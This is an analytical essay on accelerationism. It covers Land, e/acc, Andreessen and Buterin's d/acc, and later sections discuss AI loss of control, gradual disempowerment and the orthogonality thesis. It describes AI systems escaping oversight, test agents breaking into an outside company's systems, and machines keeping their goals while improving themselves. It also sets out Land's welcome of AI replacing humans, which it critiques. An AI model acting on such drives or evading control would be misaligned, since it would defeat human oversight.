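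Land's most interesting argument that the system could do without people comes from a hypothesis about the origin of life. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were crystals in clay. In his account, carbon molecules began as part of this process and gradually took over the copying, until they no longer needed the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that machines might replace living things in the same way, and Land adopts the idea, with humans in the role of the clay. The comparison depends on Cairns-Smith's hypothesis, which biologists have never confirmed, but it illustrates how something could depend completely on its host and still replace it later.

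This doesn't show that the replacement has begun. In "CyberGothic", an essay in the same collection, Land concedes a point that his admirers tend to overlook, which is that technical systems without "an autonomous reproductive system" remain parasites on human society. Carbon molecules could take over from clay because they could copy themselves. An economy would be independent of people in the same way if machines could mine the ore, build the factories, generate the power and repair one another. Until then, premise 3 is a forecast that depends on somebody building such machines.

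A weaker kind of autonomy already exists. A traffic jam would vanish if all the drivers stayed at home, but no driver in it can make it move. Similarly, the economy may not depend on any one person's decision while still depending on everyone's together. Land says in "Machinic Desire" that ownership has become as nominal as democratic sovereignty, but he can establish at most this weaker autonomy. That is still a substantial claim, because people who could stop a process together may be unable to arrange it.

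Capital also depends on states. A company that buys a tin mine relies on a registry to record its title and a court to uphold it. It pays in a currency that a central bank manages, and ships the ore through a port that the navy keeps open. According to Epoch Magazine, Land treats familiar institutions such as trade and law as surface effects of the runaway process. Even if all of these are effects of capital, capital cannot run without them.

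Land would probably answer that capital is replacing them one at a time. He mentions the drift from metal money to credit in 1993, and in 2017 he puts blockchains first in his list of the technologies that are flooding in. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that people can transfer ownership of a digital token without a bank or a court. This works for the token, but if a tenant won't leave a house, somebody still has to evict them, normally a police officer. States also need capital, for taxes and weapons, and this may make them reluctant to use their power. But that reluctance is political, and it can change much faster than a technical constraint.

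### The shrinking time for decisions

Land's 2017 essay adds the part of his argument that has lasted best. People discussing a fast-moving technology usually assume that they have time to discuss it. Land says they treat that time as constant when it can vary, because they have always had time to think before acting. They rarely ask how much time the process leaves them. He suggests that his essay has the same problem, because anyone deciding what to make of accelerationism had better do so quickly.

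A small calculation makes the claim more exact. Suppose people first notice a problem when it has reached size 1, and can no longer correct it once it reaches size 16. It has to double four times in between. If it doubles every two years, they have eight years to respond. If it doubles every six months, they have two. A legislature that takes three years to pass a law will manage comfortably in the first case and fail in the second. In general,

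time to decide = number of doublings × doubling time,

and control fails when an institution needs longer than that.

Premise 4 requires the growth rate itself to rise, a condition that follows from the formula but that Land leaves out. In a process that grows at a steady rate, however fast, the doubling time stays the same, and so does the time to decide. People will have two years to decide on the next problem, just as they did on the last. The ordinary positive feedback in premise 1 is therefore not enough.

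If a growing process takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, and at the end of them the process has no finite size. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and the term "technological singularity" borrows the word. *Fanged Noumena*'s editors mention 2012 as the year in which the circuit in Land's writings reaches "infinite density". The date comes from writings that are half fiction, so it shouldn't be judged as a precise forecast. Still, 2012 passed without a singularity, and growth that is merely fast can look like growth toward one for a long time.

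Land can defend premise 4 without a singularity. Even if every problem grows at the same steady rate, a larger and more inventive economy may produce more problems each year. A parliament with 200 working days can give ten urgent matters 20 days each, but it can give forty matters only five days each. The time for each decision falls by three-quarters, even though none of the matters develops any faster. This is close to what Land calls an implosion of decision-making, and it would frustrate a legislature in much the same way as the pacing problem that lawyers describe.

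But some institutions act faster than parliaments, and the same institution can act faster in an emergency. In March 2020 governments that normally needed months to amend a regulation closed borders, schools and much of their own economies within weeks. Stock exchanges decide some responses in advance. If share prices in the United States fall by 7 percent in a day, trading halts automatically for fifteen minutes. Land can't treat the slowness of institutions as fixed while arguing that everything else is speeding up.

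He could reply that institutions speed up by giving up the deliberation they were supposed to protect. A rule that fires automatically involves no deliberation, and a government acting in an emergency does very little. If people keep pace with the process only by acting more like machines, they have still lost control of it. "Circuitries" contains an early version of this argument, in which scientists still agonize about the moral use of technology while everyone else has stopped judging it and just functions. "Meltdown" adds that knowledge increases the disorder, because people who learn how a system works will act on what they learn and so change the system.

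This is his best point about institutions, and it is half right. Delegating a decision to a rule can weaken the judgement behind it, and emergency powers can outlive the emergency. But the trading halt is a counterexample, because it takes effect instantly to give people fifteen minutes to think. The people who set the 7 percent threshold also had time to deliberate beforehand, and it can be changed if it proves wrong. Such rules only work for dangers that someone has foreseen and can measure, so Land's worry still applies to wholly new kinds of danger.

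### Too late, and for what?

Near the end of the 2017 essay, Land imagines the human species finally declaring that it has to do something. Accelerationism, he says, can only answer, "You're finally saying that now?" The joke works because large institutions often wait to act until a problem is embarrassing. But it works as an argument only if there was a deadline for acting and it has passed. People can be too late to prevent a flood and still have time to move hospital patients upstairs. Premise 5 treats failing to stop the process as failing to affect it at all.

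Land's later politics is also in tension with the premise. According to d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, Land and the neo-monarchist blogger Curtis Yarvin accused universities, the media and government bureaucracies of obstructing acceleration toward the singularity. This accusation, which belongs to the movement known as the Dark Enlightenment, implies that these institutions can slow the process. Land could say that they delay it without stopping it, but delay is a kind of control if people can use the extra time.

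In "Circuitries", Land distinguishes control from domination, in which a master gives orders according to a plan. Control in his preferred sense is guidance into the unknown, and it emerges from the circuit without belonging to anybody. He therefore expects order without authority rather than chaos, somewhat as prices direct manufacturers who have never heard of one another. That makes his view compatible with the tight supervision of individuals that Deleuze feared.

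Fisher described a drabber result than Land did, and Spike Art Magazine argues that he was closer to the truth. He used the phrase "boring dystopia" for a world of worn-out services and petty humiliation. On this view, runaway forces have indeed subjugated people, but through lost job protections and a slow erosion of intellect, without a dramatic break. The left accelerationist Alex Williams, writing in e-flux, also doubted Land's "hypnotizing belief" that capitalist speed alone would bring about a singularity. If Fisher was right, Land could be correct that nobody controls the process but wrong about where it leads.

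Even if all five steps hold, they show only that the process will run, not whether anyone should welcome it. Land can't justify the process by its purpose, because he insists that it has none. He calls it inherently nihilistic and says that it grows in order to grow.

Lê offers the most sympathetic account of why Land sides with the process anyway. His book *Unknown Lands* came out in 2025, although Hurst (2026), in *Land Down Under*, reports that Lê wrote most of it in 2017 and 2018. In the Aeon essay, Lê argues that Land's changing positions were all attacks on human narcissism. On this account, people keep treating the universe as though it revolved around them, and their deaths show that it doesn't. Around 1988, Land thought a revolution against capitalism would be the best way to end this narcissism. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better, because a machine more intelligent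 than any person would show how limited and accidental human intelligence is. If critics ask how the process benefits people, Land can therefore reply that the question assumes the human-centred view he is attacking.

Lê's reading explains how Land could go from being a fierce critic of apartheid capitalism to being its most extravagant admirer five years later. It also shows that his enthusiasm came from a separate conviction that people think too highly of themselves, not from his premises about feedback. Land has since defended further claims about the value of intelligence as such, including that a highly intelligent system could not have just any goal. In the four texts discussed here, he mostly relies on inevitability to make his case. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2025) objects to this, demanding that a philosophical view "carry an audit trail rather than laundering its commitments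 into destiny".

Palladium describes the situation as a "Copernican crisis of humanism". Copernicus gave people good reason to stop believing that the Earth was the centre of everything, and astronomers have since worked out that the Sun will probably swallow the planet in several billion years. People can accept both findings without wanting the Earth to be destroyed sooner, and they can similarly accept Land's account of the process without wanting to accelerate it.

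## Effective accelerationism and its rivals among technologists

Land never gave people a reason to want the process to go faster, but the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) thought they had found one in physics. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum machine learning at Google and then co-founded Extropic, which designs AI chips. His co-author, Bayeslord, also wrote under a pseudonym.

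In a conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon said the founders had met in online audio rooms and bonded by "ripping on EAs [effective altruists] and AI safety". He saw both as part of a wider urge to control other people's lives, which he thought held civilization back. One speaker also described climbing out of a "nihilistic rabbit hole" about the heat death of the universe, the distant state in which no usable energy remains. A theory in which the universe favours life would appeal to someone troubled by that prospect.

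### The thermodynamic argument

Verdon and Bayeslord published their argument as a list of short notes. Put in order, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and dissipates more of it.
2. Living things do this well, and more copies of them do it faster, so the universe favours whatever replicates.
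3. Intelligence does it better still, because it finds patterns that lead to new resources.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism is the intelligence that moves resources to the most useful of them.
5. The growth of intelligence and civilization therefore follows the tendency of the universe.
6. People should help that tendency along.

Sunlight that falls on bare rock warms it, and the rock radiates the energy away as heat. Grass uses some of the light to make more grass, a farmer works out where else grass would grow, and a grain company raises the money to irrigate the next valley. At each stage, more of the sunlight does work before becoming waste heat. Verdon and Bayeslord expect artificial intelligence to continue the series beyond the Earth, where most of the available energy is. In a footnote, they credit Land with the idea that capitalism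 is a form of intelligence.

### What the physics supports

The first step draws on Jeremy England, who was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he published "Statistical Physics of Self-Replication" in 2013. He built on an equation that compares how likely a process is to run forwards with how likely it is to run backwards. In simplified form,

probability forwards ÷ probability backwards = *e*^*x*,

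where *x* is the entropy the process produces, in the physicists' natural unit. Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out. If *x* is 10, the process is about 22,000 times likelier to run forwards than backwards, which is why tea cools and doesn't reheat itself.

England applied this to a bacterium that splits in two. From the fact that the two halves almost never merge again, he calculated the least heat a bacterium must give off to grow as fast as it does. He estimated that *E. coli* gives off less than six times this minimum. So a fast-growing bacterium has to dissipate some energy, but the result doesn't imply that dissipating more would help it.

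England later proposed a broader hypothesis, dissipative adaptation, the one Verdon and Bayeslord cite. A ball on a shaking tray may hop over a ridge into a lower compartment and then be unable to hop back. Similarly, driven matter may absorb energy, use it to get over a barrier, and get stuck in an arrangement that looks well suited to absorbing energy. He and others have seen something like this in simulations of simple chemical systems.

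Verdon and Bayeslord treat the hypothesis as a law under which the universe "exponentially favors" futures that dissipate more energy. The equation doesn't support that, because it compares a process with its reverse rather than one future with another. Comparing two futures also requires knowing how easily matter can reach each one. If greater dissipation made one arrangement 150 times as likely as another, but it was 1,000 times harder to reach, the other would still be almost seven times as likely. In 2021 England and colleagues reported in *Science* that swarms of simple robots settled into arrangements in which the driving force jostled them least, which is a different tendency from absorbing as much energy as possible.

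Physics gives even less support to step 3. The Sun radiates about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, without any intelligence, and a library fire dissipates the energy in paper faster than any reader could. Verdon and Bayeslord do have a point that intelligence can open up new sources of energy, since coal lay underground for some 300 million years until people worked out how to mine and use it. But that makes intelligence one of many ways to release energy, and doesn't show that the universe prefers it.

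### From tendency to duty

Even if steps 1 to 5 were all true, step 6 would not follow. Verdon and Bayeslord say they want to follow the "will of the universe". A commenter on beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* responded with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but explains the chemistry to her instead, because the universe wills that her nitrogen and phosphorus return to the ecosystem. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but that gives him no reason to let her die.

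The laws of thermodynamics also don't support either side in the AI debate, since a parliament that bans large AI systems obeys them as much as a company that builds one. As with Land's process, a tendency that is inevitable needs no help. If people can block it, then more than one future is physically possible, and anyone choosing between them needs to know which is better as well as which is more likely.

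Verdon and Bayeslord reply that a civilization that tries to stand still will eventually lose to one that adapts. This is plausible, but someone who wants to build AI more slowly isn't asking civilization to stand still. Verdon and Bayeslord also say that humans would never have existed if every species among our ancestors had feared its successors. That is true, but while humans benefited, the species that died out along the way would have been right to worry.

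Their most interesting reply is that any sufficiently advanced intelligence should be conscious. They think unconscious "zombie" machines would lose out in evolution, so nobody needs to fear a universe full of clever machines that feel nothing. They offer no evidence for either claim, and a program that trades shares seems to compete well enough without feelings. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports that Verdon also thinks a world with less consciousness would have less value. This is an ordinary, respectable moral claim, but once Verdon accepts it, he can no longer use thermodynamics to decide what people should do. He needs to show that building AI as fast as possible is the best way to get more consciousness, and a reckless project that killed everyone might produce less of it.

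### The case without the physics

Many supporters have no interest in thermodynamics. One participant in the LessWrong thread *What is up with e/acc* describes most of them as apolitical people who like new technology and expect it to make lives longer and better. To them, slowing AI is like delaying penicillin. They think a rogue AI is so unlikely that AI would save far more lives than it might take. Another participant doubts that this is the movement's main motivation, and points to Verdon's interest in AI as humanity's successor. Either way, the penicillin argument weighs lives saved against lives lost, so better estimates could confirm or refute it.

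The founders argue that markets search for good uses of a technology better than planners do. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more. The same arithmetic applies to firms. If one of two equal-sized groups of firms stays the same size while the other grows by 20 percent, average growth is 10 percent. The faster group then has a larger share, so the average in the next round is about 11 percent. If instead one group shrinks by 20 percent and the other grows by 40 percent, the average also starts at 10 percent but rises to about 18 percent. The founders conclude that rules that make everyone behave alike slow improvement.

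Selection among firms works as long as a failing firm harms only itself. When a restaurant with a bad menu closes, its customers eat elsewhere, but a laboratory that lets a dangerous pathogen escape harms people who never did business with it. If the harm is large enough, no competitors may be left to learn from the mistake. Fitness here also means only growth, and a firm can grow by selling people things that ruin them.

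The commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* rightly says that the two sides differ mainly on whether markets make AI behave well. Markets do correct some faults. Customers will drop an assistant that deletes their files, and its maker will fix it or go out of business. But buyers can punish only the faults that they notice and that hurt them. They won't notice a fault that appears after the system has become much more capable, and they may happily pay for a system that harms somebody else.

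### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought these ideas to a much larger audience. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) bases its case on growth instead of thermodynamics. Andreessen argues that everything good depends on growth, and that technology is the only lasting source of growth because populations and natural resources have limits. He presents AI as a universal problem solver.

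Marc Andreessen's most quoted claim is that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths which a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". He names car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war as causes of death that AI could reduce. The claim that slowing AI will cause deaths is reasonable. People die when a useful treatment is delayed as well as when a harmful one is used, and officials tend to hear more about the deaths from harmful treatments.

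Andreessen's use of the word "murder" adds an accusation but no argument. Murderers intend to kill, while a person who delays a system to test it is trying to prevent deaths. If causing deaths by delaying AI is murder, causing them by releasing it too soon should be as well, but Andreessen doesn't apply the word to that case. He also condemns "any deceleration of AI", although delaying an image generator harms no patients.

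Andreessen doesn't estimate how many deaths AI would prevent or how much a delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. A 0.075 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive has the same expected death toll. A year's delay would therefore save lives overall if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by more than 0.075 percentage points. Economists have built models of this trade-off.

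In his manifesto, Andreessen lists "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among his enemies, describing them as names for a campaign against technology and life. He includes existential risk without answering any of the arguments for taking it seriously. Risk management is an odd choice for an admirer of markets, because insurers and lenders do it for profit. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he also describes the people who hold those ideas as suffering from resentment.

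Other entries on the list are easier to agree with. Andreessen opposes monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to regulate, and so do many people who favour AI regulation. He also blames the precautionary principle for the world's failure to build more nuclear power. Caution did hold back nuclear power, and coal smoke has killed a great many people since. But he is wrong that opponents of reactors invented the principle. It is usually traced to German environmental policy in the 1970s, which was largely about air pollution.

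Andreessen cites evidence for the benefits of innovation from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, while the rest goes to everybody else. Nordhaus studied the United States in the second half of the twentieth century, when governments approved drugs, certified aircraft and licensed reactors. His estimate shows that innovation in a regulated economy was enormously valuable, but not that it would have been worth more without the regulators, or that AI will resemble the average invention of those decades.

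### Whether humans benefit

Andreessen credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine" and includes him on a list of "patron saints" that opens with Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. He also adopts Land's idea of a runaway loop, and wants to place intelligence and energy in positive feedback and "drive them both to infinity". But where Land sees humanity as the temporary host of the process, Andreessen writes that the machine "works for us" and may be "the most pro-human thing there is". He looks forward to a population of 50 billion people or more.

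Land and Andreessen disagree about what drives the loop. Land thought capital expanded regardless of what anyone wanted. Andreessen thinks human wants drive the loop, and because he believes those wants are infinite, he gives people a permanent place in it as customers. He thinks they will also keep a place as workers, because of the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because she can bill clients for the hours she would have spent typing. Andreessen argues that people will likewise always find work alongside better machines.

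Ricardo's principle guarantees that people will have something worth trading, but not that trading it will earn them a living wage. The lawyer hires a secretary because her own hours are limited. If she could copy herself for 50 cents an hour, she would never pay a secretary more than that. Developers can copy software, and the cost of running it has fallen quickly, so Andreessen's guarantee holds only while computing power or something else limits the number of machines.

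Verdon and Bayeslord's views fall between Andreessen's and Land's. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon calls himself a post-humanist who expects intelligence to move into machines before it can spread to the stars. Unlike Land, he thinks the result will be good, because he expects the machines to be conscious. Whether anyone should welcome such successors is a separate moral question, but people who expect AI to cure diseases want something different from it than people who expect it to replace humans.

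The investor Garry Tan, one of e/acc's best-known supporters, calls himself a moderate Democrat and says e/acc cares about "creating as much human abundance as possible", in an exchange quoted in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023). Xenogothic, who comes from the older philosophical movement, found this very funny and took it as an admission that e/acc was a centrist form of accelerationism. In a passage quoted in Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), Lê also says that Land's ideas "radically diverge" from accelerationism as most people now understand it.

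### Defence first

A month after the manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, answered it in an essay, "My techno-optimism". He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done immense good and that delaying it harms people. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as much as its speed, and that AI needed special care because it might become more capable than the people who made it. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralized, democratic and differential.

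The last of these comes from an older principle, differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people, especially from other technologies. The principle doesn't require anybody to stop a technology forever. Suppose that a weapon will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in thirteen, leaving people exposed for three years. Bringing both forward by four years would leave them exposed for just as long, only sooner. If only the defence came four years earlier, it would arrive a year before the weapon. So even someone who agrees with Land that every possible technology will eventually arrive can care about the order in which they do.

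Air filtration is a good example of what Buterin has in mind. Twenty-one people share an office of 200 cubic metres for six hours, and one of them has an airborne infection. Epidemiologists estimate the risk to each of the others with the Wells–Riley equation:

risk = 1 − *e*^(−*dose*), where *dose* = *q* × *b* × *t* ÷ *Q*.

Here *q* is the rate at which the sick person gives off infectious doses, *b* is how much air each person breathes in, *t* is the time, and *Q* is the supply of clean air. With 20 doses an hour, half a cubic metre of breathed air an hour and 400 cubic metres of clean air an hour, the dose is 0.15 and the risk is about 14 percent. The sick person infects about 2.8 colleagues on average. If filters raise the supply of clean air to 1,600 cubic metres an hour, the risk drops below 4 percent and the average number of colleagues infected drops to about 0.7.

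If the disease spread only in offices like these, an epidemic would continue in the first but die out in the second, where each case would lead to fewer than one new case on average. The filters work even if nobody has identified the germ, so they would help against next winter's flu and against a pathogen someone designed with the help of AI. They don't help much between people talking face to face, or against a disease that spreads by touch.

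Filters also show why Buterin can't leave everything to the market. The owner of a building pays for them, but much of the benefit goes to the workers' families and to strangers on the bus, so owners will buy fewer filters than would be good for everyone. Buterin wants new ways to fund such public goods, so somebody has to decide what counts as defence. Verdon and Bayeslord's complaint about planners with crude models applies to those decisions too, although wrongly subsidizing a filter does little harm.

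The more serious objection is that many technologies serve both attack and defence. A program that finds flaws in software lets a company repair them and lets a thief exploit them. Researchers who study how a virus might evade a vaccine learn how to improve the vaccine, but also how to make the virus resist it. Even an air filter could help an attacker, since a group that had protected its own buildings would have less to fear from releasing a pathogen. In such cases, who gets the tool first and how quickly they can act on it often matter more than what the tool is. A software company that sees the flaws a month before everyone else can repair most of them.

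General-purpose AI is the hardest case, because the same system can do all of this work. In "d/acc: one year later" (January 2025), Buterin considered what to do if very powerful AI came before the defences were ready. He first proposed legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. This is a stronger restriction than anything most regulators have proposed, although d/acc began as a friendly amendment to accelerationism. Large AI chips would need fresh authorization every week from several international bodies, which could authorize all of the chips or none of them, so no one could use the mechanism to favour a friend.

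### Markets for a technology that changes markets

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) criticises e/acc from outside the technology industry, drawing on post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries. It argues that e/acc would manage a twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system. It is less concerned about e/acc's faith in technology than about its "blind faith in markets to guide technological development".

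An institution's age is a poor objection to it, since courts are older than stock markets. O'Neill and colleagues make a better point when they argue that advanced AI could remove some of the conditions under which markets serve people well. Markets respond to what people can pay for, and most people can pay because they have wages. If AI replaced most labour, markets would still respond to a billionaire's demand for luxuries, but might not respond to a former typist's need for a dentist. O'Neill and colleagues therefore want measures such as a wealth tax, a guaranteed job or a universal basic income. Andreessen rejects a basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals", a position that is easier to hold because he expects wages to rise.

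Andreessen also relies on Hayek's case against central planning, but O'Neill and colleagues turn this argument around. They argue that artificial general intelligence, which could do almost any intellectual task a person can, might remove the limits on computation that made planning fail. This answers only part of Hayek's case. The manufacturers in Hayek's example knew things about their cans and solder that they had never written down, and a faster computer can't use facts that nobody has given it. An AI system that worked in every factory might collect those facts, but whoever ran it would then hold more power than any planner in history. O'Neill and colleagues want democratic control, so they would have to say how voters could check that power.

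The remedy O'Neill and colleagues propose has a similar gap. They want AI to aim at "enough" for everyone within environmental limits, and they find a disaster harder to imagine with that goal than with endless growth. But a very capable system with a modest goal could still do harm if it misread the goal and nobody could correct it. For example, a system told to keep emissions below a cap might ration electricity to hospitals. They also recommend tools that people control rather than systems that act on their own, and that recommendation does more for safety than the choice of economic goal.

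### Where the movement stands

Verdon still defends the original argument. In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 Manifold interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he discusses the physics at length, followed by a section titled "Accelerate or Die" and another on the debate over a pause. He still runs Extropic, which is developing chips that compute with probabilities. Andreessen hasn't withdrawn his manifesto either, and on 1 January 2026 his firm rebroadcast Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. Andreessen switched his support to the Republicans after concluding that the Democrats wanted to dictate terms to Silicon Valley, and several other technology executives welcomed deregulation in Washington after the 2024 election.

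Both men would profit from the policies they recommend, since one sells AI hardware and the other invests in AI companies. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, Molly White dismisses both e/acc and effective altruism as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's usual impulses. The two men's financial interests are a good reason to check their numbers, but they don't make the investor's argument about preventable deaths false.

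Some critics now go much further. Homeland Security News Wire's *Accelerationism and the ‘Post-Labor’ Dystopia* repeats the label "Tech-Fascists" for Silicon Valley's accelerationists and discusses them alongside movements that want to bring down liberal democracy. This describes both Andreessen and Buterin poorly. In his manifesto, Andreessen praises free speech and wants liberal democracies to stay stronger than their autocratic rivals, while Buterin wants technology to make it harder for anyone to rule by force.

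## Whether an intelligence beyond human control should be welcomed

Land once called a contributor to Palladium a monkey socialist for saying that the economic system should go on serving human purposes. He could say the same of most AI safety researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent his career trying to work out how to make advanced AI safe, expects much the same outcome as Land. Both think a self-improving machine will escape its makers and humanity won't survive. Yudkowsky wants to prevent this, while Land thinks that preventing it would only preserve stupidity. They disagree partly about the facts of what a very intelligent machine would try to do, and partly about what is worth having in the future, which no forecast can settle.

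### Losing control suddenly or gradually

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A trading program that malfunctions for an hour doesn't qualify if its owner can switch it off. The report names three conditions for the severe cases: the AI can undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. A system with access to cloud computers and permission to spend money has much more opportunity than a chatbot that answers questions about train times.

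The tendency may come from a badly specified goal, or from a person who tells a system to escape because they think humans should have less control. A sincere follower of Land could therefore create it deliberately. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems couldn't yet operate on their own long enough for this to happen. That was before July, when AI agents under test broke into an outside company's systems.

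The report concentrates on active loss of control, in which an AI system works to undermine the people overseeing it. A footnote excludes passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer steer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if automated trading, shipping and power systems react to one another in ways that nobody can predict or correct, neither humans nor machines are in control.

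Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how passive loss could become permanent. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work and the thinking. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state that could do without people. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, both reasons weaken.

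In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay to supply a customer's coffee, and she buys it with money she is paid. If machines replace most workers, this exchange of work, wages and goods breaks down, as O'Neill and colleagues also warn. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves employers more dependent on machines.

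Culture has a similar safeguard. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to carry them, so an ideology that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them. Once AI systems can create, spread and respond to ideas, an ideology could survive without benefiting any human.

States have needed citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave even autocrats a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. Suppose a government collects 100 billion dollars a year, 80 billion of it from workers and 20 billion from AI companies. A month-long general strike that stops the workers' taxes costs it about 6.7 billion. If workers instead pay 20 billion and AI companies 80 billion, the same strike costs the government about 1.7 billion, and it would lose more if the companies left.

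Kulveit and colleagues think people would struggle to use one of these systems to correct another. Voters might want a law to protect jobs, but the companies replacing workers would have more and more money to spend on lobbying and advertising. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Either outcome could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing them.

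*Gradual Disempowerment* fills a gap in Land's account. An economy that runs without any one person's consent still depends on people collectively, and the paper describes how that dependence could end one job at a time. Land would welcome that. In *Book review Xenosystems*, jessicata, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes him calling "the organization of society to meet human needs" a "degraded perversion".

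*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps advancing while human institutions decay. Chip factories need steady power, peaceful trade and customers who can pay, so a serious breakdown might stop the AI progress that caused it. The objection is stronger against scenarios of collapse than against the milder outcome, in which the economy thrives.

Oil states provide a rough test of the claim about governments. Several Gulf monarchies rely largely on oil money and give their citizens generous benefits but little power. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, yet its government still answers to voters, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. So a state can remain responsive when it needs its citizens' taxes less. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and staff its army, so its example doesn't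 show what would happen if a state needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their labor.

### Can any intelligence have any goal?

Whether people should fear machines that no longer need them depends on what those machines would pursue. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and goals vary independently, like the two axes of a graph. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. A superb planner could have the final goal of curing malaria or of counting the grains of sand on a beach.

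The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't imply that all of them are equally likely, or that engineers know how to build a machine with the goal they want. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind can't hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent machine might not discover what is morally right or want to do it. It could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty lets people grasp moral truths, or it could have other desires strong enough to override its desire to do right. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning for the rest of the week.

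Almost any final goal gives an agent reasons to survive, gather resources and improve its own abilities. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro called these basic AI drives, and Land built his reply on them. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes Land's claim that the drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land argues that every final goal in nature began as a means to something else before creatures came to pursue it for its own sake. He considers intelligence's drive to improve itself the most important.

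The taste for sugar fits Land's account of where goals come from. Sweetness helped our ancestors find energy-rich food, and people now enjoy it for its own sake, even in diet cola, which lacks the energy. A goal that began as a means can therefore persist when it no longer serves its original purpose. Bostrom's thesis allows for this, but Land's conclusion rules it out. Pollack adds that if nature contains no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own goals, and he chooses human ones.

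### A paperclip maximizer that can rewrite its goals

Suppose a machine's only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible over the whole future. It can edit its own code, and it considers replacing this goal with Land's, an endless increase in intelligence. It has to judge the change by its current goal, because it hasn't yet adopted the new one. If it expects to make a million paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it will keep its goal. It may still make itself vastly more intelligent, because that would let it make more paperclips.

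Omohundro reaches the same conclusion about a robot that plays chess. On his website, Self-Aware Systems, he expects the robot to improve its algorithms to play better chess, but says "it will usually not want to change its own goals". Omohundro (2008) also argues that self-improvement is hard to prevent. If designers gave a machine a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build a second machine without that revulsion. So he agrees with Land that the drive to self-improve is powerful, but thinks it serves whatever goal the machine already has.

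The word "usually" is needed because Bostrom describes cases in which an agent would change its final goal. Suppose the paperclip machine and an equally strong rival that wants staples are competing for 1,000 tonnes of metal. A war would destroy 200 tonnes and give each an even chance of winning the rest, so the paperclip machine would get 400 tonnes on average. If both can rewrite their goals and verify the result, they can instead adopt a shared goal of half clips and half staples. The paperclip machine should accept, because 500 tonnes would then go to clips. It would be changing its final goal to get more clips, and the new goal is no closer to valuing intelligence for its own sake.

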